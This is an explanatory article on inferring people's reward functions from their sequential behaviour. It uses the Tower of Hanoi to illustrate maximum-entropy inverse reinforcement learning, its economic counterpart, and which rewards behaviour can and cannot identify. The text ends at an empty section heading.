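# Inferring people's reward functions from their behaviour in sequential tasks, with and without evaluative feedback

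## Sequential tasks, rewards and feedback

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. A reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each situation it can be in, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The problem is the inverse of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell first posed the inverse problem in 1998, according to an overview on the forum LessWrong. One of his reasons was that humans and animals have no reward function that anyone can see directly.

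Much of the research since then aims to train machines from human examples, but the same calculation can also describe the humans. Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2024), in *Fostering human learning in sequential decision-making*, had people solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, some with a comment on each move and some without. They then used the moves to estimate how much each group appeared to value each position. The puzzle is small enough to describe completely, so it is a good source of examples.

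### The Tower of Hanoi

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas invented the Tower of Hanoi in 1883. It has three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes. The solver moves one disk at a time, may take only the top disk from a peg, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. In the classic version, the solver moves the whole stack from one peg to another, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, or 15 for four disks (Romik, 2008, *Shortest paths in the Tower of Hanoi graph and finite automata*). Gupta and colleagues used a variant in which all four disks start on the left peg and the target is a randomly drawn arrangement.

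Each of the four disks can sit on any of three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order of the disks within a peg, so there are 3⁴ = 81 arrangements. Gupta and colleagues number the pegs 0, 1 and 2 from left to right and write an arrangement as four digits, smallest disk first. The start is 0000. In 1110 the three smaller disks sit on the middle peg and the largest is still on the left. (Romik, and Park (2008), in *The group of symmetries of the Tower of Hanoi graph*, write the largest disk first, so the same arrangement appears as 0111 in their papers.)

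Now draw a dot for each arrangement and a line between any two that a single legal move connects. The drawing is a large triangle made of three smaller ones with 27 dots each, and the position of the largest disk determines which of the three a dot belongs to. The triangles' numbers do not match the pegs' numbers, which is easy to trip over:

| Triangle | Place in the drawing | Largest disk on | Code ends in | Direct way in from T1 |
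|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | top | peg 0 | 0 | (the start, 0000, is here) |
| T2 | lower left | peg 2 | 2 | 1110 → 1112 |
| T3 | lower right | peg 1 | 1 | 2220 → 2221 |

The largest disk does not move within a triangle, so each triangle is a copy of the three-disk puzzle and splits into three smaller triangles of nine states each.

Only three lines join the big triangles, because of the size rule. The largest disk can move only when nothing lies on top of it, and only to an empty peg, so the three smaller disks must all be on the remaining peg. If the largest disk is on peg 0, it can move to peg 2 when the smaller disks are on peg 1 (1110 → 1112), or to peg 1 when they are on peg 2 (2220 → 2221). The third line, between 0001 and 0002, connects T2 with T3. Every path out of T1 passes through 1110 or 2220, and Gupta and colleagues call such gateways critical states.

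Their targets always lie in T2 or T3, and they write that the optimal path from T1 to T2 must use the step 1110 → 1112, and the one to T3 the step 2220 → 2221. A solver who isn't following an optimal path can also reach T2 through 2220, across T3 and over the third line. That takes seven moves to 2220, one into T3, seven more to 0001 and one into T2, so the solver arrives at 0002 on move 16. The direct route enters T2 on move 8 and reaches any state in it by move 15 at the latest. The detour is therefore always longer, though only by one move for a target at 0002. Park proves more generally that a shortest path that starts with all disks on one peg never moves the largest disk more than once. (Between two arbitrary arrangements it may have to move twice, as Romik explains.) An efficient solver with a target in T2 must therefore pass through 1110, and a real solver usually does but doesn't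 have to.

### States, moves and values

A *state* is a complete description of the situation, in the wording of *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning. In the puzzle, four digits describe the state. A *move* (called an "action" in the technical literature) is what the person does in a state, such as shifting the smallest disk from peg 0 to peg 1. The *transition* is the change of state that follows, here 0000 → 1000. Every move in the puzzle has one certain result. When a move can have different results, as when turning a steering wheel on a wet road, the transition is a set of probabilities. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and moves in one attempt. The shortest one from the start into T2 passes through the states 0000, 1000, 1200, 2200, 2210, 0210, 0110, 1110, 1112. A *policy* gives the probability of each move in each state. At 0000, for example, the probability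 might be 0.7 for putting the smallest disk on peg 1 and 0.3 for putting it on peg 2.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes sequential tasks as those in which moves influence later situations as well as immediate rewards. The first move of the puzzle is an example. A solver who needs to reach 1110 should put the smallest disk on peg 1. Putting it on peg 2 leaves the solver seven moves from 1110, as far as before, and nothing on the board shows that the move was a mistake.

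Rewards belong to states. For the target state Gupta and colleagues set a reward of 1, and for every other state 0. The *return* is the total reward from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. If γ is 0.9 and the target is two moves away, the return of going straight there is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Stanford's *RL Basics* gives a rule of thumb that a discounted reward still matters up to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. In a puzzle that can take 15 moves, a reward of 1 at that distance is worth about 0.21 if γ is 0.9 and 0.86 if γ is 0.99.

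Three more quantities describe how good a position or a move is for someone who follows a given policy π:

$$V^\pi(s) = \text{expected return from state } s$$
$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \text{expected return from making move } a \text{ in } s \text{, then following } \pi$$
$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

V and Q are long-run values. The last quantity, the *advantage*, measures how much better a move is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose the target is 1112 and a person is at 1110. Three moves are legal. Moving the largest disk to peg 2 solves the puzzle, while moving the smallest disk to peg 0 or peg 2 does not. The person makes the solving move half the time and each wrong move a quarter of the time, and always reverses a wrong move on the next step. Let γ be 0.9, and let the attempt end at the target. The solving move then has Q = 0.9. Making a wrong move and returning to 1110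 takes two steps, so a wrong move has Q = 0.81 × V. Averaging over the moves gives V = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 × V, so V ≈ 0.76 and each wrong move has Q ≈ 0.61. The advantage is about +0.14 for the solving move and −0.14 for each wrong move.

Reward and value are easy to confuse. In the example, the state 1110 has zero reward but high value, so a solver may aim for it only because of where it leads. If inverse reinforcement learning assigns a high *reward* to 1110, this literally means something stronger, that the person acts as if being in that state were worth something in itself. It is hard to say whether behaviour alone can support that interpretation.

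### The inverse question

Later work builds on the formulation in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). Given observed, optimal behaviour in a task with known states and transitions, Ng and Russell look for the reward function that the behaviour optimises. They treat two cases in which the observer knows the entire policy, one with a separate reward for each state and one with rewards built from a few features of the state. In a third case, which they call more realistic, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. Experiments with people always belong to that third case. People also make mistakes, which the assumption of optimal behaviour rules out. The maximum-entropy version that Gupta and colleagues use relaxes this assumption by making better moves more likely rather than certain.

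Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that imitation learning, which copies behaviour, can recover a person's decision rule from enough pairs of states and moves without assuming that the moves are optimal. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, argue for inferring the reward function instead because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

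"Succinct" is an accurate description of the reward function in this puzzle. The three corner states (0000, 1111 and 2222) allow two moves each and the other 78 allow three, so a full policy for one target takes 159 independent probabilities. The reward function that Gupta and colleagues gave their program is a table of zeros with a single 1. Changing the target means changing the policy over much of the board, but only moving the 1 to another cell in the reward table.

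To see why a reward function is "transferable", suppose the experimenter forbids the step 1110 → 1112. A copy of an efficient solver's policy still leads to 1110 but gives no useful move from there. Someone who knows that the solver wants to reach the target can work out the route through T3. Rawat and Rust give a real example from economics, which has a parallel tradition of inferring preferences from choices over time. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the tax has varied too little for past behaviour to show what a lower one would do. Economists estimated what car owners wanted under the existing tax and used this to compute how they would behave under others. The argument depends on having found the right reward. Two reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well but, as Rawat and Rust show, predict different behaviour once the transitions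 change.

Researchers may also infer rewards to understand behaviour rather than to build something. Ng and Russell mention using the method to find out what reward a "natural system" is optimising, and Gupta and colleagues' study has that purpose. They wanted to understand what guides people through the puzzle, which copying the moves would not have shown them.

### Feedback to the person and feedback from the person

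*Evaluative feedback* judges a move or a whole trajectory, for example as "good", "bad" or a score. Instructive feedback names the correct move and, according to Marmara University's lecture slides *Evaluative Feedback*, does not depend on the move the learner made. If a solver at 1110 with the target 1112 shifts the smallest disk, evaluative feedback may be "bad move", while instructive feedback would be "largest disk to peg 2". The two differ little in this puzzle because no state offers more than three moves and a solver can find the right one by elimination, whereas in chess "bad move" leaves dozens of alternatives open.

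Feedback can meet the inference of rewards in two quite different ways, depending on who is judging whom.

Sometimes a *teacher* judges the moves of the *learner* whose reward is being inferred, as a chess coach judges a pupil's. The coach's verdicts are not evidence of what the pupil wants, but they may change what the pupil does next, and therefore the trajectories from which an observer later infers the pupil's reward. The observer then has to ask whether the feedback changed the pupil's goals, their knowledge of the game, or only their next move.

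In other cases the person is the teacher and judges somebody else's behaviour, like a passenger rating a driver. These judgements are evidence of what the person wants, as good as their own actions and sometimes better. Acting can be an awkward way to express a preference. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of someone who wants coffee every morning at eight and would find it much easier to say so than to get up and make it several days in a row. People can also judge things they cannot do. Most can tell whether a simulated figure is running properly, as The Gradient observes, but hardly anyone could specify the joint controls that would make it run.

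In Gupta and colleagues' study, the participants were learners and their teacher was a program. The program started from the reward of 1 at the target, computed the best achievable value of every state, and compared the values before and after each move. (The paper describes this value as "proportional" to the length of the shortest path to the target, but with this reward it falls as the path gets longer, because it is multiplied by γ for every extra move.) The verdicts depended only on the target and the rules, so a move was "good" if it brought the participant closer to the target, whatever the participant was trying to do at that moment.

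The models that Gupta and colleagues later apply to people's use of evaluative feedback come from research in which the roles are reversed. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a human watches an artificial agent and gives it feedback, and the agent learns from that feedback.

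## How maximum-entropy methods turn trajectories into rewards

If someone solves the Tower of Hanoi in the fewest possible moves, a reward of 1 at the target explains their behaviour, but so does a reward of 0 everywhere, because every solution is then optimal, including the shortest. This ambiguity makes it hard to infer what people want from their behaviour. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing the problem.

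One earlier method dealt with the ambiguity by looking for a reward under which the observed behaviour is clearly better than every alternative. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that often no such reward exists when behaviour is imperfect. They proposed the method that Gupta and colleagues later applied to the puzzle.

### Matching visits

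Their starting point was an idea that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. It assumes that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of *features*, numbers that describe the state:

$$r(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots + \theta_k f_k(s)$$

A road's features might be its length and speed limit. In a small puzzle, each state can have its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The weights θ are then the per-state rewards, and adding up the features along a trajectory counts the visits to each state.

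Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy with the same average feature counts as the person. Leaving discounting aside, a trajectory's total reward is the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by its weight, so two policies with equal average counts earn equal average rewards whatever the weights are. Suppose the person visits one state twice per attempt and another once. The person collects 5 from these states if they are worth 3 and −1, and 6 if they are worth 1 and 4. An imitator with the same visit counts collects the same total as the person in either case, so it can match the person's reward without knowing what the states are worth.

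Different patterns of behaviour can produce the same feature counts. Suppose a task has three possible trajectories, A, B and C, and one feature that records whether a trajectory passes through a certain state, which only C does. If 40% of people pass through that state, C must have probability 0.4, but the remaining 0.6 can be split between A and B in any proportion. Ziebart and colleagues point out that Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing among these possibilities.

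### The least committal distribution

Ziebart and colleagues took their rule from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued in 1957 for choosing the probability distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with the data. Entropy, the sum of −P ln P over all outcomes, measures how spread out a distribution is. With two outcomes, it is 0.693 if they are equally likely, 0.500 if their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and 0 if one is certain. In the example, the rule gives A and B a probability of 0.3 each, since nothing in the data favours either.

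*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) also mentions a game-theoretic defence of the rule. In this game, an adversary picks the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, and a forecaster is penalised for giving a low probability to what then happens. Forecasting with the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected penalty.

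The formal problem is to choose a probability P(τ) for every trajectory τ so as to

$$\text{maximise } -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,f(\tau) = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$$

Here f(τ) stands for the feature counts of τ, and f̃ for their average over the observed trajectories. The standard technique gives each condition a multiplier: one θ for each feature count, and a λ for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

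$$-\ln P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for P(τ) gives

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau')}$$

The multipliers θ can be read as reward weights, although the original problem contains no reward. Under those weights, θ·f(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, so the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In the example, C is 0.4/0.3 times as likely as A, so the special state has a reward of ln(4/3), or about 0.288.

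Under this model, trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.718 times as likely. Every possible trajectory has a nonzero probability, so no mistake can contradict the model. A reward function that is zero everywhere no longer explains all behaviour, because it now predicts that people take all trajectories equally often. Some ambiguity remains, since different reward functions can produce the same distribution over trajectories.

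### When a move can have several results

The derivation assumes that the person chooses the whole trajectory. That is reasonable in the Tower of Hanoi, but on a wet road part of the trajectory depends on chance. Ziebart and colleagues accounted for chance by multiplying the exponential by the transition probabilities. They called this an approximation and justified it by assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

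The approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose a person can either stop, for a reward of 0, or take a gamble that gives a reward of 2 or −10 with equal probability, which averages −4. The approximation gives the gamble a weight of 0.5e² + 0.5e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 3.69 and stopping a weight of e⁰ = 1, so it predicts that the person gambles 79% of the time. Almost all of the gamble's weight comes from the winning outcome, as if the person could choose to win.

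Gleave and Toyer trace the error to the quantity that the method maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts, one from the person's choice of moves and one from the randomness of the transitions. Maximising both together favours moves with uncertain results. The remedy is to maximise only the first part, the *causal entropy*:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \gamma^t \ln P(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

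*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey) introduced this version for situations where information arrives step by step. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) applied it to decisions, games and control. "Causal" means that each move may depend on the states so far but not on later ones (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, 2026). In the example, the gamble's weight becomes the exponential of its average reward, e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, and the predicted share of gamblers falls from 79% to 1.8%.

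In the Tower of Hanoi, every legal move has one certain result and every attempt starts at 0000, so the transitions contribute no entropy and the two versions agree. When γ is below 1, Gleave and Toyer prove this agreement for a modified likelihood that gives later moves less weight. It holds for ordinary probabilities only if γ is 1. Gupta and colleagues describe their model with the trajectory formula, but they fit move probabilities computed from discounted values, so with γ below 1 the model they fit differs slightly from the one they describe.

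### The algorithm

A solver can make several million different sequences of 15 moves from the start, so it is impractical to add up Z trajectory by trajectory. The usual algorithm works through the states instead:

1. Guess a reward for every state, for example 0.
2. Compute the long-run values from two equations, the *soft Bellman equations*:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

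3. Turn the values into move probabilities, P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).
4. Work out how often someone with these probabilities would visit each state. Put a probability of 1 on the starting state, pass it along the moves step by step, and add up what each state receives.
5. Subtract these expected visits from the observed ones, and change each state's reward by a small multiple of the difference.
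6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the differences are close to zero.

In step 2, s′ is the next state. Q and V depend on each other, so the program starts from arbitrary values and applies the equations repeatedly until the values converge. If the task has a fixed number of moves, the program can instead start at the last move and work backwards.

An ordinary planner would set V to the largest Q, but here V is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the Q-values, which is a softened maximum. It is very close to the largest Q when one move is far better than the rest (Q-values of 5 and 0 give 5.007), but clearly above it when several moves are about equally good (0 and 0 give 0.693). V also equals the average Q under the resulting probabilities plus the entropy of those probabilities, so Gleave and Toyer describe the modelled person as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomising.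 The exponent in step 3, Q − V, is a soft counterpart of the advantage.

Steps 4 and 5 come from maximum likelihood, the search for the rewards that make the observed moves as probable as possible. The quantity to maximise is the sum of the log-probabilities of all observed moves:

$$\ln P(\text{data}) = \sum_i \sum_t \big[\,Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t}) - V(s_{i,t})\,\big]$$

where i runs over the attempts and t over the moves in each. With certain transitions and γ = 1, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and every attempt contributes its total reward minus V of the starting state. Now raise the reward of one state by a tiny amount. The total reward of an attempt rises by that amount for each visit the person actually made to the state. V of the start rises by the amount times the number of visits the model expects. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore observed visits minus expected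 visits, and at the top of the hill the two are equal, which is the condition that Abbeel and Ng began with. (With γ below 1, each observed move contributes the discounted visits expected after it minus those expected before it.) When transitions are certain, the log-likelihood has no lower peaks on which the climb could get stuck.

A fork in a road can illustrate the algorithm. Left and right each lead to an end state, and γ is 1. Of ten people, eight go left and two go right. Both rewards start at 0, and in each round the algorithm adds to each reward the whole difference between the observed and expected shares of people going that way.

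| Round | Reward, left | Reward, right | Predicted share going left | Observed minus expected, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.300 | −0.300 | 0.646 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.454 | −0.454 | 0.713 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.542 | −0.542 | 0.747 | 0.053 |
| in the end | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.800 | 0 |

The log-likelihood rises from −6.93 to −5.00, and the final gap between the rewards is 1.386. This gap also follows directly from the formula, because left is four times as likely as right, so its reward is higher by ln 4. Rewards of 1.386 and 0 fit just as well, since only the gap affects the likelihood.

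The estimate is sensitive with so few people. If one more of the ten had gone right, the gap would be ln(7/3) = 0.847, and if one more had gone left, it would be ln 9 = 2.197. If all ten had gone left, the gap would have no finite estimate, because a larger gap would always fit better. Ziebart and colleagues use an update rule that also restrains the weights, which limits this growth. The problem matters for a puzzle with 81 states, some of which hardly anyone visits.

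In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found that the procedures published in 2008 and 2010 compute the expected visits in step 4 only approximately, which the original authors confirmed to them. Most programs available online follow those procedures. Snoswell and colleagues wrote an exact procedure and compared all three on FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a slippery grid of 16 squares. They gave each procedure 50 demonstrations and repeated the experiment 50 times. They measured error as the value an agent loses by planning with the inferred reward instead of the true one, summed over all states. The average error was 55.2 for the exact procedure, 634.0 for the 2008 version and 596.7 for the 2010 version. The exact procedure also fitted the demonstrations much better, with a log-likelihood of −133, compared with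 −336 for the 2008 version and −365 for the 2010 version.

The 2008 procedure can do poorly even without random transitions like those in FrozenLake, where one would expect its approximation to be at its worst. Snoswell and colleagues also tested it on taxi trips in Porto, using a road network with deterministic transitions, and it predicted routes far less well than assuming that drivers take the shortest one. The older procedures also require all demonstrations to have the same length, but attempts at the Tower of Hanoi vary in length. The exact calculation may therefore still be needed when transitions are deterministic.

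### What a branch is worth

In a modified version of the fork, going left still ends the trip, but going right leads to a second fork with two end states, each with a reward of 0. Eight people in ten still go left.

The soft value of the second fork is ln(e⁰ + e⁰) = ln 2 = 0.693, even though both options there have zero reward. For left to remain four times as likely as right, its reward must exceed this value by ln 4, which makes it ln 4 + ln 2 = ln 8 = 2.079. The three trajectories then have weights 8, 1 and 1, so their probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which preserves the four-to-one ratio. The inferred reward of the left branch has risen by half, although people have made the same choices as before.

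All else equal, the model gives a branch more probability when there are more ways to continue from it. This follows from applying the entropy principle to whole trajectories, since two continuations of equal reward together have twice the probability of one. An alternative model, which other researchers had used before 2008, makes the probability of a move proportional to the exponential of the value of its *best* continuation. This alternative gives the left branch a reward of ln 4 in both versions of the fork.

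Ziebart and colleagues argue against the alternative with a similar drawing. Three roads of equal reward lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. Their own model gives each road a probability of one third. The alternative gives the separate road 50% and the other two 25% each, and these figures change on the return trip from B to A. They consider it a defect that equally good routes can have different probabilities. Their objection seems right for drivers who compare whole routes before setting out, but a driver who decides at each junction might well choose the roads with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%.

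Ziebart and colleagues also compared the two models on data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh who had driven more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403. The most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the alternative and 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. The maximum-entropy model also gave the real routes about 2.9 times as much probability on average as the alternative did. Part of that difference may come from a computational shortcut that limited the maximum-entropy model to a fixed set of reasonably good routes, leaving fewer routes to spread the probability over. The data favour counting continuations, but the gain in predicted distance is small, and it may not carry over to beginners at the Tower of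 Hanoi, who know their task far less well than taxi drivers know their city.

In the puzzle, a solver who chooses among legal moves with equal probability makes each move with probability 1/2 at the three corner states and 1/3 at the other 78. Each passage through a corner therefore makes a trajectory 1.5 times as likely as one of the same length that passes through an ordinary state instead. The model can reproduce this difference only by assigning corners a higher reward. With enough data from this solver, the algorithm would conclude that corners are worth ln 1.5 = 0.405 more than all other states, even though the solver has no preference among states.

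How the analyst treats the end of an attempt can have a much larger effect on the size of the reward inferred at the target. If all rewards are 0 and the task never stops, a state with three moves has a soft value of about ln 3/(1 − γ), which is 11 for γ = 0.9. All of this value comes from the possible continuations. If the attempt ends at the target, the target has no continuations, so it needs a reward of about 11 before the model predicts that a solver one move away is as likely to enter it as to make either of the other moves. With a reward of 1, like the one in Gupta and colleagues' feedback program, the modelled solver would almost always make one of the other moves. The road model of Ziebart and colleagues avoids this by giving every stretch of road a negative reward and the destination a reward of 0.

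### The same model in economics

Economists arrived at the same equations from different assumptions. In a *dynamic discrete choice* model, which John Rust developed in 1987 from earlier work on one-off choices, people always take the best option rather than randomising. The value of each option includes a component that the person knows but the researcher doesn't, and that changes from one decision to the next. If this component follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, then the probability that an option is the best one is exactly exp(Q − V), with the same Q and V as in the algorithm. Rawat and Rust work through the derivation and call the two models nearly identical in form. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) treats them as a single model.

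Like the algorithm above, Rust's estimation procedure has an inner loop that solves the soft Bellman equations for a trial reward and an outer loop that adjusts the reward to increase the likelihood.

The randomness means something different in economics and in inverse reinforcement learning, and so does the ln 2 at the second fork. For an economist, ln 2 is the expected value of the better of two private components that each average zero. Someone choosing between two restaurants tonight gains from having both options, because by then they will know which one they feel like. In inverse reinforcement learning, ln 2 is a bonus for randomising, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about that bonus. Neither interpretation fits a puzzle very well, because a solver gains little from having three legal moves rather than two if only one of them leads towards the target.

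The economic version also has an explicit scale σ for the private components, which is only implicit in the algorithm above. It enters the choice probabilities as a divisor, exp(Q/σ). Van der Laan and colleagues note that behaviour cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the amount of noise, so by convention researchers set σ to 1. Inferred rewards are therefore measured in units of the person's own noise. At the first fork, a group that goes left 8 times in 10 has a reward gap of ln 4 = 1.386. A second group that goes left 16 times in 17 has a gap of ln 16 = 2.773, twice as large. The second group may prefer the left branch twice as strongly, or it may have the same values and choose with half the noise. This matters when comparing people who received feedback with people who did not, because feedback that only made people more careful would enlarge every difference between their inferred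 rewards.

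## How far behaviour determines the reward of each state

If an experimenter could watch the same person solve the puzzle an unlimited number of times, and the person never tired or learned anything, the experimenter would know the exact probability of every move in every state. Several quite different reward functions would still fit those probabilities equally well.

### What unlimited data leaves open

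These reward functions can differ in scale, because doubling all rewards and the noise σ doubles every Q and V but changes no probability. The ratios between reward differences do not depend on σ. For example, if a group prefers the target to a gateway state three times as strongly as it prefers the gateway to an ordinary state, the factor of three holds for any σ. These ratios are therefore a better basis for comparing groups than the rewards themselves.

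A larger ambiguity appears if rewards may depend on the move as well as the state. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its *potential*, and change the reward of each move from s to s′ as follows:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this change, *potential-based shaping*, leaves the best policy as it was. It also leaves a soft-optimal policy as it was. To see why, try Q(s,a) − Φ(s) as the new long-run value of each move. Every Q in a state has then fallen by the same amount, so the soft value of the state has fallen by that amount too, to V(s) − Φ(s). Putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

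$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,[V(s') - \Phi(s')] = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The guess is therefore the equation's only solution. Q − V is the same as before for every move, and so is the move's probability.

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at the gateway 1110 and 0 everywhere else. Every move into 1110 then earns an extra 9, and every move out of it loses 10. Someone who passes through gains 9 and loses 10 one move later, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. Under this reward function people seem to value entering the gateway highly, yet it predicts exactly the same behaviour as the original. If the potential rises towards the target, shaping instead rewards progress on every move, much as the comments "good move" and "bad move" do.

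*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that for any policy that gives every move some probability, and any choice of soft values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both. The puzzle has 240 pairs of a state and a legal move, and a policy supplies 159 independent numbers, so 81 remain free, one for each state. If all the soft values are set to zero, the reward of a move is the logarithm of its probability, as van der Laan and colleagues point out. This describes a person for whom the future is equally good wherever they go, and who likes each move exactly as much as they tend to make it. Nobody could refute that description by watching the person play. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, similarly explains that behaviour reveals how attractive the moves in a state are relative to each other, but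 not how much of that attraction is immediate.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to shaping when every move has one certain result. When results are uncertain, one can also raise the reward of one result and lower that of another, as long as the move's average reward stays the same. An observer who sees trajectories rather than the policy also learns nothing about moves that no trajectory can reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and moves. Unreachable states can occur in the puzzle too, because Gupta and colleagues limited participants to one and a half times the minimum number of moves. The limit is 12 moves for the target 1112, so attempts at that target never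 reach a state 13 or more moves from the start.

These theorems depend on people making mistakes. If someone always makes a best move, their behaviour can't reveal any change of reward that keeps the same moves best, and Skalse and colleagues show that this leaves the reward much less determined than shaping alone would. A soft-optimal person makes every mistake sometimes, and the frequency of a mistake measures how much reward they lose by making it. That measure is only as accurate as the assumption that mistakes follow the soft-optimal formula.

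Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one move in each state. Kang explains that in John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, that move was the replacement, whose cost was part of the model. No move in the Tower of Hanoi has a known reward. Gupta and colleagues assign rewards to states rather than moves, which excludes most shaped rewards because they differ between moves from the same state.

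### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose that two sets of per-state rewards, r₁ and r₂, lead to the same soft-optimal policy. The log-probability of moving from s to a neighbouring state s′ is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), and it must be the same under both. Let D(s) be the difference between the two soft values of a state, V₁(s) − V₂(s). Then

$$r_1(s) - r_2(s) = D(s) - \gamma\,D(s')$$

The left side does not depend on s′, so the right side must be the same whichever neighbour the person moves to. D must therefore have the same value at all neighbours of any given state.

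At the start of the puzzle, the neighbours of 0000 are 1000 and 2000, so D is equal at those two states. The neighbours of 1000 are 0000, 2000 and 1200, so D is equal at those three. All four states therefore share one value, and the same reasoning extends this to every state of the puzzle. In general, D is equal at any two states connected by a walk with an even number of steps. If a connected graph contains a cycle of odd length, such as the triangle 0000, 1000, 2000, every pair of states has such a walk, because adding a trip round the cycle to an odd walk makes its length even. D is then a constant c, and r₁ and r₂ differ by (1 − γ)c in every state. Behaviour therefore determines all 81 rewards except for a single number added to each. No observer could detect that number, because the person receives it whatever they do.

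A grid on which people move up, down, left or right has no odd cycles, because if it is coloured like a chessboard, every move goes to a square of the other colour. D can therefore have one value on black squares and another on white ones, so two constants remain free. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every black square doesn't change the behaviour, since a walker who has to move alternates between the colours anyway. A "stay" move removes the second constant, because a state that is its own neighbour forms an odd cycle of length one. The grid in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) has such states at its edges, where anyone who walks into the wall stays put.

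The derivation agrees with the published theorems. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if moves from some third state lead to both, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. They prove that, when moves are deterministic, behaviour determines per-state rewards up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Their paper also includes the chessboard case, which adds c to the rewards of one class of states and subtracts c/γ from those of the other. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, D is a shaping potential, and in the Tower of Hanoi only a constant potential turns one set of per-state rewards into another. Kang discusses a later method that relies on per-state rewards and finds that it needs deterministic moves, a sufficiently connected graph and data that cover the graph. If any one of these is missing, the shaping ambiguity returns.

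Behaviour can contradict the assumption that rewards depend only on the state. Apart from the free constant, 80 numbers must account for 159 probabilities, so the probabilities must satisfy 79 conditions. One condition concerns the triangle at the start. Suppose someone moves the smallest disk on to the next peg (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 0) twice as often as in the opposite direction. The odds of the forward move are then 2 in each of the three states, so their product is 8. Under per-state rewards the product must be 1, because each of the odds is the exponential of γ times the difference between two soft values, and the differences cancel around the triangle. The example is realistic, since a well-known recipe for the classic puzzle moves the smallest disk in the same direction on every other move. The algorithm would still return a reward map for such a person, but the map could not reproduce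 their behaviour.

The derivation also assumes that the discount factor γ is known. For every γ between 0 and 1, some set of per-state rewards produces the same policy. If the analyst's γ is smaller than the person's, the inferred reward map includes a multiple of the long-run values.

### When the attempt ends at the target

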